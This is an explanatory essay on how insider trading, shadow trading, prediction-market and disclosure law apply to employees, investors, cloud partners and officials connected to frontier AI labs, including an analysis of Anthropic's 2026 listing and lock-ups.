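It is hard to judge whether a secret is material to a reasonable investor when it concerns something that may never happen. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, and then agreed to one. The justices held that whether merger talks are material depends on how probable the merger is and how much it would matter to the company, so talks can be material before the two sides have agreed on a price and structure.

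By the same reasoning, lab staff can't assume that a model's scores are immaterial just because training hasn't ended. Suppose the scores halfway through training suggest a 30% chance that the finished model will be able to replace a publisher's main product. If it can, its release would cut the publisher's share price by 15%. The expected fall is 30% of 15%, or 4.5%, which most investors would want to know about. If the chance were 2%, the expected fall would be 0.3%, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. The Court set no threshold and didn't tell judges to do this calculation, so the engineer can't know exactly when the scores become material.

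It also matters whose shares the engineer trades, because the same score could be vital to a small lab that sells only AI models but minor to a company as large as Google.

The closest precedent for a promising score may be a mining case. In November 1963, the Texas Gulf Sulphur Company drilled a hole in Ontario and brought up a core remarkably rich in copper and zinc. Nobody could tell from one hole how much ore there was, but several insiders bought shares and call options before the company announced its discovery the following April. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the first core was already material. It treated the insiders' purchases as evidence of this, since some of them had never bought call options before. If an engineer saw a score and bought options for the first time that evening, the purchase would likewise be evidence that the score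 was material.

The court also decided that a director had bought shares too soon after the announcement, because the news hadn't yet reached most investors. An engineer who trades a few minutes after a launch post goes up could also be trading too soon.

### Trading other companies' shares

The engineer owes no duty to the shareholders of a chip maker or a software firm, but trading those companies' shares on the lab's secrets can still be fraud because it may deceive the lab. The Supreme Court approved this theory, called misappropriation, in United States v. O'Hagan, a case against a law firm partner.

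The firm's client, Grand Metropolitan, was secretly planning to bid for the food company Pillsbury. O'Hagan did no work on the bid, but he bought Pillsbury shares and call options and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. The U.S. Supreme Court held that someone in his position could be guilty of securities fraud even though he owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders. He had deceived his own firm and its client by pretending to be loyal while trading on their secret.

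The fraud is deceiving the source, so a trader who tells the source about the plan beforehand doesn't commit fraud. The Court accepted this, although such a trader might still break state law. A lab could therefore probably short a publisher's shares just before launching a rival product, or let its staff do so, without breaching Rule 10b-5. The investors on the other side would lose as much as if an employee had traded in secret. Nagy argues in *Reframing the Misappropriation Theory of Insider Trading Liability* that the theory the Court endorsed is too narrow.

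The lab's permission wouldn't always be enough. If a chip supplier had told the lab about a new product in confidence, the engineer might owe a duty to both companies. The Court said that a trader who owes a duty to two parties but tells only one of them about a planned trade may still be liable.

### Shadow trading and the Panuwat case

O'Hagan bought shares in the company about to receive the bid. In shadow trading, a person uses a secret from one company to trade shares in another that is economically linked to it. The SEC brought its first shadow trading case against Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation.

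The SEC said Medivation's chief executive emailed senior staff in August 2016 about Pfizer's strong interest in buying the company. Within minutes, Panuwat bought call options on Incyte, another cancer drug maker. He had no secret information from Incyte itself. When Medivation announced its sale four days later, Incyte's shares rose by about 8%, presumably because investors thought it might be bought next.

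A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. That September the judge denied him a new trial and ordered him to pay $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. The law firm Patterson Belknap describes the penalty as three times his profits, which implies that he made about $107,000.

Much of the dispute is about one sentence in Medivation's insider trading policy. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) explains that the policy barred staff from using the company's secrets to trade shares in "another publicly traded company", including "significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors". Panuwat argues that the list is complete and that Incyte fits none of its categories, because Incyte and Medivation made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge decided that "including"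 meant the list only gave examples. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* reports that he also found the companies were connected because they worked in the same niche of the drug industry.

The Ninth Circuit heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and asked whether a written policy would override an employee's general duty not to misuse the employer's secrets. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of Panuwat and suggested that the SEC would still win if there was any evidence that the companies were competitors. Akin Gump thinks even VanDyke's comments point to a new trial at most. By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling. If the SEC wins, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory.

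The case for materiality could be stronger against the engineer than against Panuwat, because a lab may be more closely linked to a company its model could displace. Medivation's sale affected Incyte only by making investors think about which company might be bought next, whereas a tool that reviews contracts competes for a legal publisher's customers. Wolters Kluwer's 13% fall on 3 February 2026 shows that investors can care a great deal about such competition. But Anthropic had aimed those plugins at particular professions. Materiality would be harder to prove for a general model that might slightly weaken hundreds of software firms, because a court could doubt that the news is important to any one of them.

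The engineer's duty depends on the wording of the lab's documents. A policy like Medivation's would explicitly cover chip suppliers, but it would cover a software firm only if the firm counted as a competitor, or as a customer because it pays to use the lab's models. Buying shares in the chip supplier could therefore be easier to prove as a breach of duty than shorting the software firm. But it could be harder to prove that the information was material to the chip supplier, since one lab's plans may change only a small part of a large chip maker's sales. If VanDyke's view prevails, the same trade could be legal for staff at a lab with a narrow policy but fraudulent for staff at one with a broad policy.

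Panuwat's case was also civil. To convict the engineer of a crime, prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was wilful. Michael and colleagues mention the view that the current SEC may be less interested in novel theories such as shadow trading. If it does act, it can still take back the profits. Law360's *SEC Disgorgement Powers Stay Intact After High Court Fight* reports a 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the agency needn't identify victims first. That ruling would help if thousands of strangers had bought the shares.

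### Telling a friend

The leading case on tips is *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). Raymond Dirks, a financial analyst, heard from a former officer of an insurance group that the group was committing a massive fraud. He investigated and told clients, who sold their shares before the public found out. The Supreme Court cleared him. It held that insiders who pass on a secret breach their duty to shareholders only if they do so for personal benefit, and this insider had wanted to expose a crime.

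Giving a secret to a friend or relative who trades on it can count as a benefit to the insider, even if no money comes back. The Supreme Court said that this is like trading on the secret and handing over the profits, and it confirmed the rule in *Salman v. United States* (2016). So if the engineer could not lawfully make a trade, they can't lawfully tip a friend to make it either. The friend who trades is also liable if they knew, or should have known, that the engineer was breaking a confidence.

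Careless talk is harder to judge, because an engineer who complains about work over dinner, without expecting anyone to trade, may have given no gift and received no benefit. Michael and colleagues note that in New York's federal courts, a tipper must at least understand that the tip violates a confidence. A researcher who sends alarming test results to a journalist is in much the same position as Dirks's source. The lab could dismiss or sue the researcher, but the government would struggle to treat the leak as insider trading, even if a reader traded on the story.

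### Betting on the release date

The government has relied on commodities law rather than the SEC's Rule 10b-5 because a contract on a release date isn't a share in a company. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 copies much of Rule 10b-5's wording and forbids fraud in connection with commodities, futures and swaps. It doesn't expressly prohibit insider trading, and JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* points out that commodity markets have always relied on traders' private information to find accurate prices. A grain company, for example, may trade on what it knows about its own stocks. That freedom doesn't extend to an employee who uses the company's secret without permission.

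In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff advised that misusing confidential information in breach of a duty of trust is illegal on prediction markets too (advisory reproduced in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory*, 2026). They discussed the YouTube editor's case and that of a political candidate who had bet on his own candidacy on Kalshi. Kalshi took back $246.36 from the candidate, fined him another $2,000 and suspended him for five years, because its rules forbid bets on outcomes that the trader can influence. An executive who sets a model's release date would break the same rule by betting on that date.

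The advisory gives the staff's view of the law, and a court could disagree. It says only that the two traders had "potentially" broken the law. The main uncertainty is whether these contracts are swaps, which the defendants in the Google and Venezuela cases deny. Giovanetto writes in *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge* that appeals courts have already split on related issues, with the Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits differing on how to classify contracts about sport and how far federal law displaces state law.

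Staff of private labs can also be liable. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* warns that employees of private companies face the same civil and criminal risks as those of public companies when they bet on confidential business information.

The rules are also changing. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed new limits on which event contracts exchanges may list (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, a CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). In November, two members of Congress introduced a bill to encourage whistleblowers to report insider trading on these markets (Bulusu, *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading*, 2026).

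### Shorting bitcoin

An engineer who learns that an unreleased model has found a weakness in bitcoin's cryptography might short bitcoin. US regulators treat bitcoin as a commodity, not a security, so Rule 10b-5 doesn't cover a sale of bitcoin, but it does cover a sale of shares in a fund that holds bitcoin. The engineer could therefore make nearly the same bet under either commodities or securities rules.

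The CFTC's Rule 180.1 covers fraud in commodity sales as well as futures, and an engineer who secretly used the lab's finding would have deceived the lab as O'Hagan deceived his firm. But courts have had few chances to apply the rule to cryptocurrency trades based on an employer's secrets. Prosecutors have often instead used the wire fraud law, which forbids using electronic communications in a scheme to take property by deception and applies to any asset.

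That law has limits too. In 2025 the federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. The court held that the information he used had to be the company's property, which meant it needed commercial value to the company, but the jury could have convicted him without finding that it had any. A lab could more easily show commercial value for a cryptographic discovery, which it could use to sell security services, than for a launch date.

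### Resigning and starting a fund

The engineer isn't free to trade on the lab's secrets after leaving. Confidentiality agreements usually continue after a job ends, and a former employee who trades on a specific unpublished result can still be deceiving the old employer. The engineer is free to use general skills and beliefs, such as knowing how labs train models or expecting labs to need more electricity.

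Information that has lost some of its value with age falls in between. Michael and colleagues point out that stale information is less likely to be material. However, no fixed waiting period makes it safe to trade on. A test score from a model that the lab has since released is probably no longer material, but a plan to build a data centre in three years could remain material for most of that period.

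Analysts are also allowed to combine public facts with nonpublic ones that are individually unimportant, under what lawyers call the mosaic theory. A former engineer could use this theory to defend a trade based on public chip orders and a few minor memories of the lab, but the defence fails if one of those memories is material and confidential. A new fund also has to be careful about any confidential information its staff bring with them, because US investment advisers must have reasonable procedures to prevent its misuse, whether or not anyone trades on it.

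### Officials who receive briefings

An official who hears about an unreleased model in a government briefing may never have promised the lab anything. The STOCK Act of 2012 largely removed this obstacle to an insider trading case against federal officials by stating that members of Congress, their staff, and executive and judicial officials owe a duty of trust to the government and to US citizens. A senator who shorts a software company after a classified briefing on a new model could therefore be guilty of insider trading even without deceiving the lab.

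Members of Congress must also report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days. Cases against them are hard to prove because the Constitution protects their legislative work and may prevent prosecutors from using what happened in a committee briefing as evidence. The Act doesn't cover state officials, such as the Californians who receive labs' risk reports under SB 53, but the ordinary misappropriation rule could.

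Commodities law has its own ban on trading on confidential government information. Lawyers call it the Eddie Murphy rule because he starred in *Trading Places*, a 1983 film in which two brothers try to corner the orange juice market with a stolen crop report. The law firm Sidley says the CFTC first used the rule in the Venezuela case, according to Intelligize.

### The European rule

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, forbids people to trade on inside information they have through their job, and anyone else to trade on information that they know, or ought to know, is inside information. It defines inside information as precise, unpublished information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities and would probably have a significant effect on the securities' price. The ban applies even if nobody was deceived, and the engineer's lab could not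 make the trade lawful by giving permission.

The regulation applies to trading in securities listed in Europe, wherever the trader lives. Wolters Kluwer's shares trade in Amsterdam. An engineer in San Francisco who shorted them before the launch of a contract-reviewing tool would have a weaker defence under the regulation than under US law, because Panuwat's argument on appeal about what his employer's policy covered would hardly matter. The engineer could still argue that the launch wasn't precise information about Wolters Kluwer.

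European law also treats uncertain events differently. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that information about a future event can be inside information only if there is a realistic prospect of the event occurring, however large its potential effect on prices. A 30% chance of a very damaging product might therefore count in the United States but not in Europe. But an intermediate step can itself be inside information, so a striking test score could qualify even if the release was still doubtful.

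European law also leaves less of a gap for insider trading in Bitcoin. Since December 2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has banned insider dealing in cryptocurrencies that trade on EU-regulated platforms.

### Should it be illegal?

In *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), the law professor Henry Manne argued that companies should be free to let insiders trade. He thought salaries reward innovators badly, because nobody can say in advance what an innovation will be worth. Someone who had just invented something valuable could buy the company's shares before the news came out and make a profit roughly in proportion to the invention's importance. Their buying would also move the price towards its correct level sooner. Manne thought few people would lose by this, because most of those who sold to the insider had already decided to sell, and might even get a slightly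 better price.

Manne's argument about pay is weak for today's leading labs, which already give staff large amounts of stock. Trading also rewards people for knowing something, whether or not they contributed to it. An assistant who sees the launch calendar could earn as much as the engineer who built the model. An insider can also profit from failure by shorting the lab before a disappointing release, and may then have a reason to hide good news from colleagues or delay an announcement. Bets against other companies fit Manne's theory even less well, because the profits depend on how much those companies' shares fall, which may have little to do with how useful the new model is.

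Manne's point about prices is stronger. If lab staff could bet freely on release dates, prediction markets would probably forecast those dates better, and companies that depend on the labs' models could plan accordingly. In Kyle's model, even a single round of insider trading moves the price halfway to its true value. But an insider who is still trading has an incentive to keep the remaining information secret, whereas the lab could announce it to everyone at once.

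This accuracy comes at other traders' expense. In O'Hagan's case, the Supreme Court reasoned that investors would hesitate to put money into a market where people could freely trade on stolen secrets, because their disadvantage "cannot be overcome with research or skill". An outside analyst, however good at testing models, can't discover a score that exists only on a lab's computers. Investors' hesitation is a reason for the ban even if each seller loses only a little.

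There is some evidence that investors do care. In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), the economists Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk compared countries before and after they adopted insider-trading laws. Passing a law had no clear effect on the return companies had to offer investors to raise money, but that return fell significantly after a country's first prosecution. Countries that start to prosecute may also be improving their markets in other ways, so the prosecutions may explain only part of the drop.

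## What do buyers and sellers of lab shares know?

Anyone who buys shares in a frontier lab has to wonder why the seller is selling. The seller may know that the next model is disappointing, or may just want to buy a house. Economists call this problem adverse selection. When buyers can't tell whether a seller has good or bad private news, the people most eager to sell are those with bad news. George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, whose owners know which ones are faulty.

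Suppose a lab's shares are worth $140 if its unreleased model is good and $60 if it is poor. Both are equally likely, and the staff know which is true. A buyer who knows only the odds might offer the average, $100. The staff would keep their shares if the model was good and sell if it was poor, so the buyer would pay $100 for shares worth $60. Once buyers realise this, they offer only $60, and staff who know the model is good don't sell.

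In practice, some people sell whatever they know, because they need the money. Call their share of the staff q, and call the two possible values H and L. When the news is good, only these people sell. When it is bad, everyone does. The most a buyer can pay without expecting a loss is

price = (qH + L) / (1 + q)

The price is $76 if a quarter of the staff need money and about $94 if three quarters do. An employee who sells on bad news gains $16 a share in the first case and about $34 in the second, at the expense of colleagues who have to sell when the news is good. Like the uninformed traders in Kyle's model, those colleagues make it harder for buyers to tell which sellers have bad news.

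Lab staff have many innocent reasons to sell. Much of their pay is stock, and they may owe tax on it before they can sell any. An employee who receives $1 million of shares and owes 40% tax needs $400,000 in cash. Staff also depend on one company for their salary and their savings. An employee with 95% of their wealth in the lab's shares loses almost half of that wealth if the price halves. If they sell half the shares beforehand and keep the cash, they lose only about a quarter. Selling can therefore be sensible even for someone who expects the price to rise.

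### Selling before the listing

Staff at a private lab can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or approves the sale. In a tender offer, outside investors or the company itself offer to buy shares at a set price for a limited time. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic took out $14 billion in private share sales over five years. OpenAI had completed at least eight sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion.

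Most of that money came from one sale in October 2025, when current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The buyers included SoftBank, Thrive Capital, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. All are professional investors, and some already owned part of OpenAI. News reports gave the price and the buyers' names, but not what OpenAI had told the buyers about its unreleased models.

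Sellers in private deals sometimes ask the buyer to sign a "big boy" letter, in which the buyer acknowledges that the seller may know important things the buyer doesn't. The letter makes it harder for the buyer to sue later, but it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing a fraud case.

The companies' valuations rose after these sales, whereas they should have fallen if staff had mainly been selling ahead of bad news. The table uses Wilson's figures, except for the $500 billion.

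| Sale | Valuation at the time | Later valuation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $58 billion | $350 billion, early 2026 | 6 times |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $730 billion, March 2026 | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350 billion | $900 billion, by June 2026 | 2.6 times |

Part of each increase came from money the companies raised in between, so the gain per share was smaller. Many sellers still gave up large gains, but the figures don't show who sold. Researchers who knew that Claude was improving quickly may have kept their shares while colleagues in other departments sold, as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

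In May 2025, Anthropic bought back shares from its staff. In a buyback, the company may be better informed than the sellers, because its executives know more than most employees about upcoming models and fundraising. The staff who sold got a bad deal, but that alone doesn't show that Anthropic took advantage of them.

An old price also gives informed staff an advantage. In June 2026, as OpenAI filed draft papers for its own listing, it began planning a tender offer based on its March valuation of $730 billion. That price couldn't reflect anything that happened in April and May, public or not. Employees who had seen three more months of sales figures and test results could have judged whether it was now too high or too low.

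### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). The company had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share, but Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, and the banks raised the price to $83. Anthropic (2026) put the final total at 1,127,000,000 shares, or $93.5 billion at that price.

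The seven founders each sold 3,378,378 of those shares for about $280 million, or $1.96 billion together, which was about 2% of the total. In an article published on 26 November, Novaknown stressed that the founders' money was safe while people who had bought in the first public trade had lost 27%. The price has since recovered. In the table, the first day's closing price comes from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), the latest price from *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (MarketWatch, 2026), and the others from Novaknown.

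| Point | Price per share |
|---|---|
| Founders' sale | $83.00 |
| First public trade, 19 November | $111.50 |
| Close, 19 November | Just over $97 |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 |

*Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery". Nine days later the shares were worth nearly 50% more. A founder who had kept the 3,378,378 shares until 3 December would have been about $129 million better off.

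The size of the sale suggests that the founders wanted cash. At $74, the midpoint of the original price range, 3,378,378 shares are worth almost exactly $250 million. The founders seem to have picked a round sum and then kept the number of shares the same when the price rose. They had settled that number before they knew how the market would react. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders would sell 23,648,646 shares, exactly seven times 3,378,378.

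According to the prospectus, Dario Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his shares. Someone who expected terrible news would have wanted to sell far more, although a founder who tried to would have alarmed investors. Chris Liddell, a director, bought about $5 million of shares at the offer price. This doesn't prove that the founders had no bad news, because some of what they know may not have come out yet, but the sale is weak evidence that they had any.

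### Who could sell, and when

After a listing, an agreement called a lock-up usually makes insiders wait before they can sell their shares. Banks ask for lock-ups mainly to keep heavy selling from pushing the price down, but lock-ups also limit trading on inside information. Novaknown reports, based on the prospectus, that Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages.

| Holders | Earliest sale | Amount |
|---|---|---|
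| Employees, consultants and some other insiders | First day of trading | 10% of their locked-up shares |
| Larger holders | 15 December 2026 | 1.8% at first |
| Employees | After the results for 2026 | Another 35% |
| Founders | About 180 days after the listing | 29% |

Making employees wait for the annual results prevents them from selling a large part of their stock while only insiders know the figures. It is less useful against trading on secrets about models, because a company's accounts don't show what its next model can do.

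The early release of 10% covered up to 315 million shares, worth about $35 billion at the first public price. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) also reported that staff could sell on the first day. Officers and directors must report their trades to the SEC, and by 26 November none had reported a sale on the open market. Ordinary employees don't have to report theirs, so outsiders can't tell how many sold, or whether those who had tested the newest models sold more than those who hadn't. Anthropic or the SEC could make that comparison from share records and lists of who had access to each model.

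The price movements since then don't settle the question either. An employee who sold in the first trade had avoided a 27% loss by 24 November, which might have looked like inside knowledge, but had missed a 9% gain by 3 December.

Index funds have to buy a company's shares when it joins their index, whatever they think of its prospects. MSCI planned to add Anthropic to its indexes at the close on 30 November, and the company joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, six days after larger holders can start to sell. The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) says the Nasdaq-100 change could bring in billions of dollars. If any of the larger holders have bad news, the index funds' buying will make it easier for them to sell at a good price.

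### What buyers learned before the listing

Existing investors knew much more about Anthropic's business than the public did. The Information's *What Anthropic's IPO Investors Want to Know* says that they had "a window into its torrid growth and projections", while public investors would first get a full financial picture from the prospectus. Outsiders had to look for clues in other companies' documents. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counts 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none filed by Anthropic.

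Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus by 1 June and published the document on 26 October. Between those dates, some people learned more than others about the company's finances. On 29 September, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses* (Nolan, 2026) described a leaked version obtained by Fortune. In mid-October, Anthropic told potential investors at a private meeting in San Francisco that its revenue was still growing rapidly, but more slowly than before. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reports that some attendees thought afterward that the company would have to limit its target price. US rules allow such meetings before an offering, but only with large institutional investors.

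Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October didn't include full third-quarter results, which appeared in an amended version on 2 November. Some people accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this is unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing. He says prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value when the third-quarter revenue figure came out. The people at the private meeting may therefore have had a modest advantage, though they had no listed Anthropic shares to sell.

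Buyers learned less about unreleased models than about revenue. SEC rules call for a company to describe its progress on important new products, but don't require test scores or launch dates. None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the prospectus concerns what a particular unreleased model can do, though they include Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI, which the company says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. The prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

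A careful reader could have worked out that Anthropic expected to build extremely powerful models, but not how close it was to doing so. The Axios report on the two labs' unreleased models appeared in late November. It described the models as both very powerful and difficult to control, so it is hard to say whether an investor who bought at $83 would have paid more or less after reading it.

### What early investors can see

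Large investors in private companies often negotiate a right to information. The National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, publishes a model agreement that many start-ups adapt. It gives major investors annual and quarterly accounts, a budget and the right to inspect the company's records. They must keep what they learn confidential and use it only to monitor their investment. These rights end when the company goes public.

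An investor may also get a seat on the board. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, joined Anthropic's board after Spark led a funding round in 2023. Other investors send an observer, who attends meetings and reads board papers but can't vote. Microsoft got an observer seat at OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

These terms vary, and labs don't publish most of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said under oath that some investors have continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information, and that they would lose it if they made more than passive investments in competitors. That condition protects OpenAI from its rivals, but it doesn't stop an investor from trading shares in a software company that doesn't compete with OpenAI.

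Several investors in the labs also trade listed shares. Altimeter and Dragoneer, two of the four firms that led the $65 billion round Anthropic announced in May 2026, invest in both private and listed companies, as did the Situational Awareness fund. Such a fund might hear in a fundraising presentation that a lab is about to sell a legal product. If it then shorted $100 million of a publisher's shares and they fell 13%, as Wolters Kluwer's did, it would make $13 million. It would also breach a confidentiality clause like the one in the model agreement and could face a shadow trading case.

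A fund in that position also has a commercial reason not to make such a trade. A lab that found out could exclude the fund from its next funding round, and a stake in Anthropic bought in early 2025 would have earned far more than $13 million. That reason is weaker for a junior analyst at the fund, who has no stake to lose and might trade from a personal account. There is no public case of a lab's investor, or an investor's employee, being accused of such a trade.

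### What cloud partners can see

Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply computing power to labs, sell access to the labs' models and own shares in the labs. They generally have little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that "strategic business partners" hold most of its Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. Court documents that became public in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or board observer.

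A partner without voting rights can still have valuable information. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It found that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others didn't have.

Microsoft has had the broadest publicly disclosed access. Under its agreement with OpenAI, announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. The announcement said that this research could include models meant only for internal deployment. A right to use a model doesn't guarantee regular reports of its test scores, but it could give some Microsoft employees knowledge of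 systems that OpenAI never plans to release.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023) that OpenAI showed him GPT-4 in September 2022, six months before its public release. It answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice biology questions correctly. Microsoft's Bing chatbot also ran on GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI released it, so thousands of people used the model without being told which one it was. Nobody has shown that anyone traded on this early access.

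Partners sometimes get early access to a model for reasons other than investment. The 40 or so organisations with early access to Claude Mythos included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Fortune (2026) says the programme was restricted to defensive cybersecurity work, to give defenders a head start on protecting important software. These companies learned in detail what Mythos could do, while investors outside the programme had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish.

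### What changes when a lab lists

Selective disclosure means giving important information to some outsiders before others. In 2000 the SEC restricted it with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") because companies had been telling favoured analysts and investors about their results first. The rule applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, which are mostly listed ones. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have had to follow it for years and Anthropic now has to, but OpenAI doesn't because it is still private.

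If a senior official of a listed company deliberately gives an analyst or investor material nonpublic information, the company must publish it at the same time. If the official discloses it by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within a day. In 2022, AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million to settle an SEC case over private calls in which its staff told analysts about weak smartphone sales.

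Anthropic would therefore face new limits if it repeated its October meeting with investors. It could publish the same revenue figures immediately or ask everyone in the room to promise confidentiality. Regulation FD exempts most communications about a registered share offering, so companies can still answer investors' questions while selling new shares.

The rule has much less effect on early access to models. It covers disclosures to market professionals, such as analysts and fund managers, and to shareholders who are likely to trade on what they hear. It doesn't cover disclosures made in ordinary dealings with customers and suppliers, or to anyone who has agreed to keep the information confidential. Anthropic can still show an unreleased model to 40 companies or let a cloud partner prepare to host it. It's less clear whether the rule covers disclosures to a partner that owns Anthropic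 shares, but Anthropic can comply by having the partner sign a confidentiality agreement.

SEC guidance says that Regulation FD also doesn't apply when a company tells its own employees confidential information, because they already owe it a duty of trust. This holds even though most of the employees own shares. Amodei can therefore keep giving a long talk twice a month to thousands of shareholders, as long as they are all employees.

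Regulation FD also doesn't require a company to reveal anything. Anthropic can keep a model secret from all its outside shareholders for months, as long as the silence doesn't make its other statements misleading. But if it held another buyback while it had an important secret, it would have to disclose the secret or wait, just as one of its engineers would have to before trading.

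## What does a lab gain by choosing when to announce?

A lab can lawfully keep a result secret for months, but investors may infer something from its silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, investors should treat silence as a sign of the worst possible news.

Suppose a lab's shares are worth between $0 and $100, depending on how good its next model is, and every value is equally likely. The lab has tested the model, investors know this, and anyone can check the results it publishes. At first, investors pay the average, $50, for shares in a lab that publishes nothing. Labs whose shares are worth more than $50 then publish their results. Shares in the remaining labs must be worth between $0 and $50, so investors now pay only $25 for them. Labs whose shares are worth more than $25 then publish too, and this continues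 until only a lab with the worst possible model has no reason to publish.

Real labs don't fit these conditions well. Publishing a result can help a rival, and investors often don't know whether a lab has any results to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty lets companies hide bad news.

### How a lab can hide bad news

Suppose investors think there is a 75% chance that a lab has finished testing its model, and a lab that hasn't finished can't prove it. Out of 100 labs in this position, 25 have no results, and their shares are worth $50 on average. The other 75 have results, which put the value of their shares anywhere from $0 to $100, spread evenly. The lowest third, 25 labs with shares worth less than $33.33, announce nothing, and their shares are worth $16.67 on average.

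Investors therefore see 50 silent labs, half with no news and half with bad news. Their shares are worth $33.33 on average, halfway between $50 and $16.67, so investors pay $33.33. At that price, a lab worth less gains by hiding its results and a lab worth more gains by publishing them, so no lab has a reason to change what it does.

If p is the probability that a lab has results, the cutoff is

cutoff = $100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

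| Chance that the lab has results | It hides results worth less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | $41.42 |
| 75% | $33.33 |
| 99% | $9.09 |

A lab can hide a mediocre result while investors are unsure whether its model is finished, but staying silent hurts the lab more once reporters write that the model is done. Until then, shares worth $10 can trade at $33.33, although the law may stop the lab and its staff from selling at that price. Labs that truly have no news are undervalued as a result, because investors also value their shares at $33.33 when they are worth $50 on average.

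A rival's launch can also prompt a lab to announce its own results. If Google releases an excellent model, investors may pay less for labs that have announced nothing, and a lab with a decent result may then do better by publishing it. Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer showed in 2011 that bad news about a market can set off a cluster of company announcements in this way. Labs that launch within days of each other may therefore be reacting to the same event rather than trying to spoil a rival's launch.

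### Launches timed against rivals

Two launches on the same day, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026, don't show that either lab chose the date because of the other. Better evidence would be a change in a lab's launch plans or an explanation from someone who helped choose the date.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to draw attention away from Google, and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their work.

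On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell sharply over DeepSeek, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later, but that was roughly on schedule, since Altman had said on 17 January that it would come out in about two weeks.

The evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI released GPT-5.2 early because of competition from Google. After Google released a strong model in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, and The Verge reported that the company had moved up the release of GPT-5.2. Simo told reporters that the code red had helped with the model but wasn't the reason it came out that week.

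Labs also rush or delay announcements of research results. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI announced its result on a Saturday and Google waited until Monday, which gave OpenAI two days of headlines to itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the organisers had asked labs to let experts check the results and let the students enjoy their success first. An OpenAI researcher said that an organiser had asked OpenAI to wait only until the closing ceremony was over.

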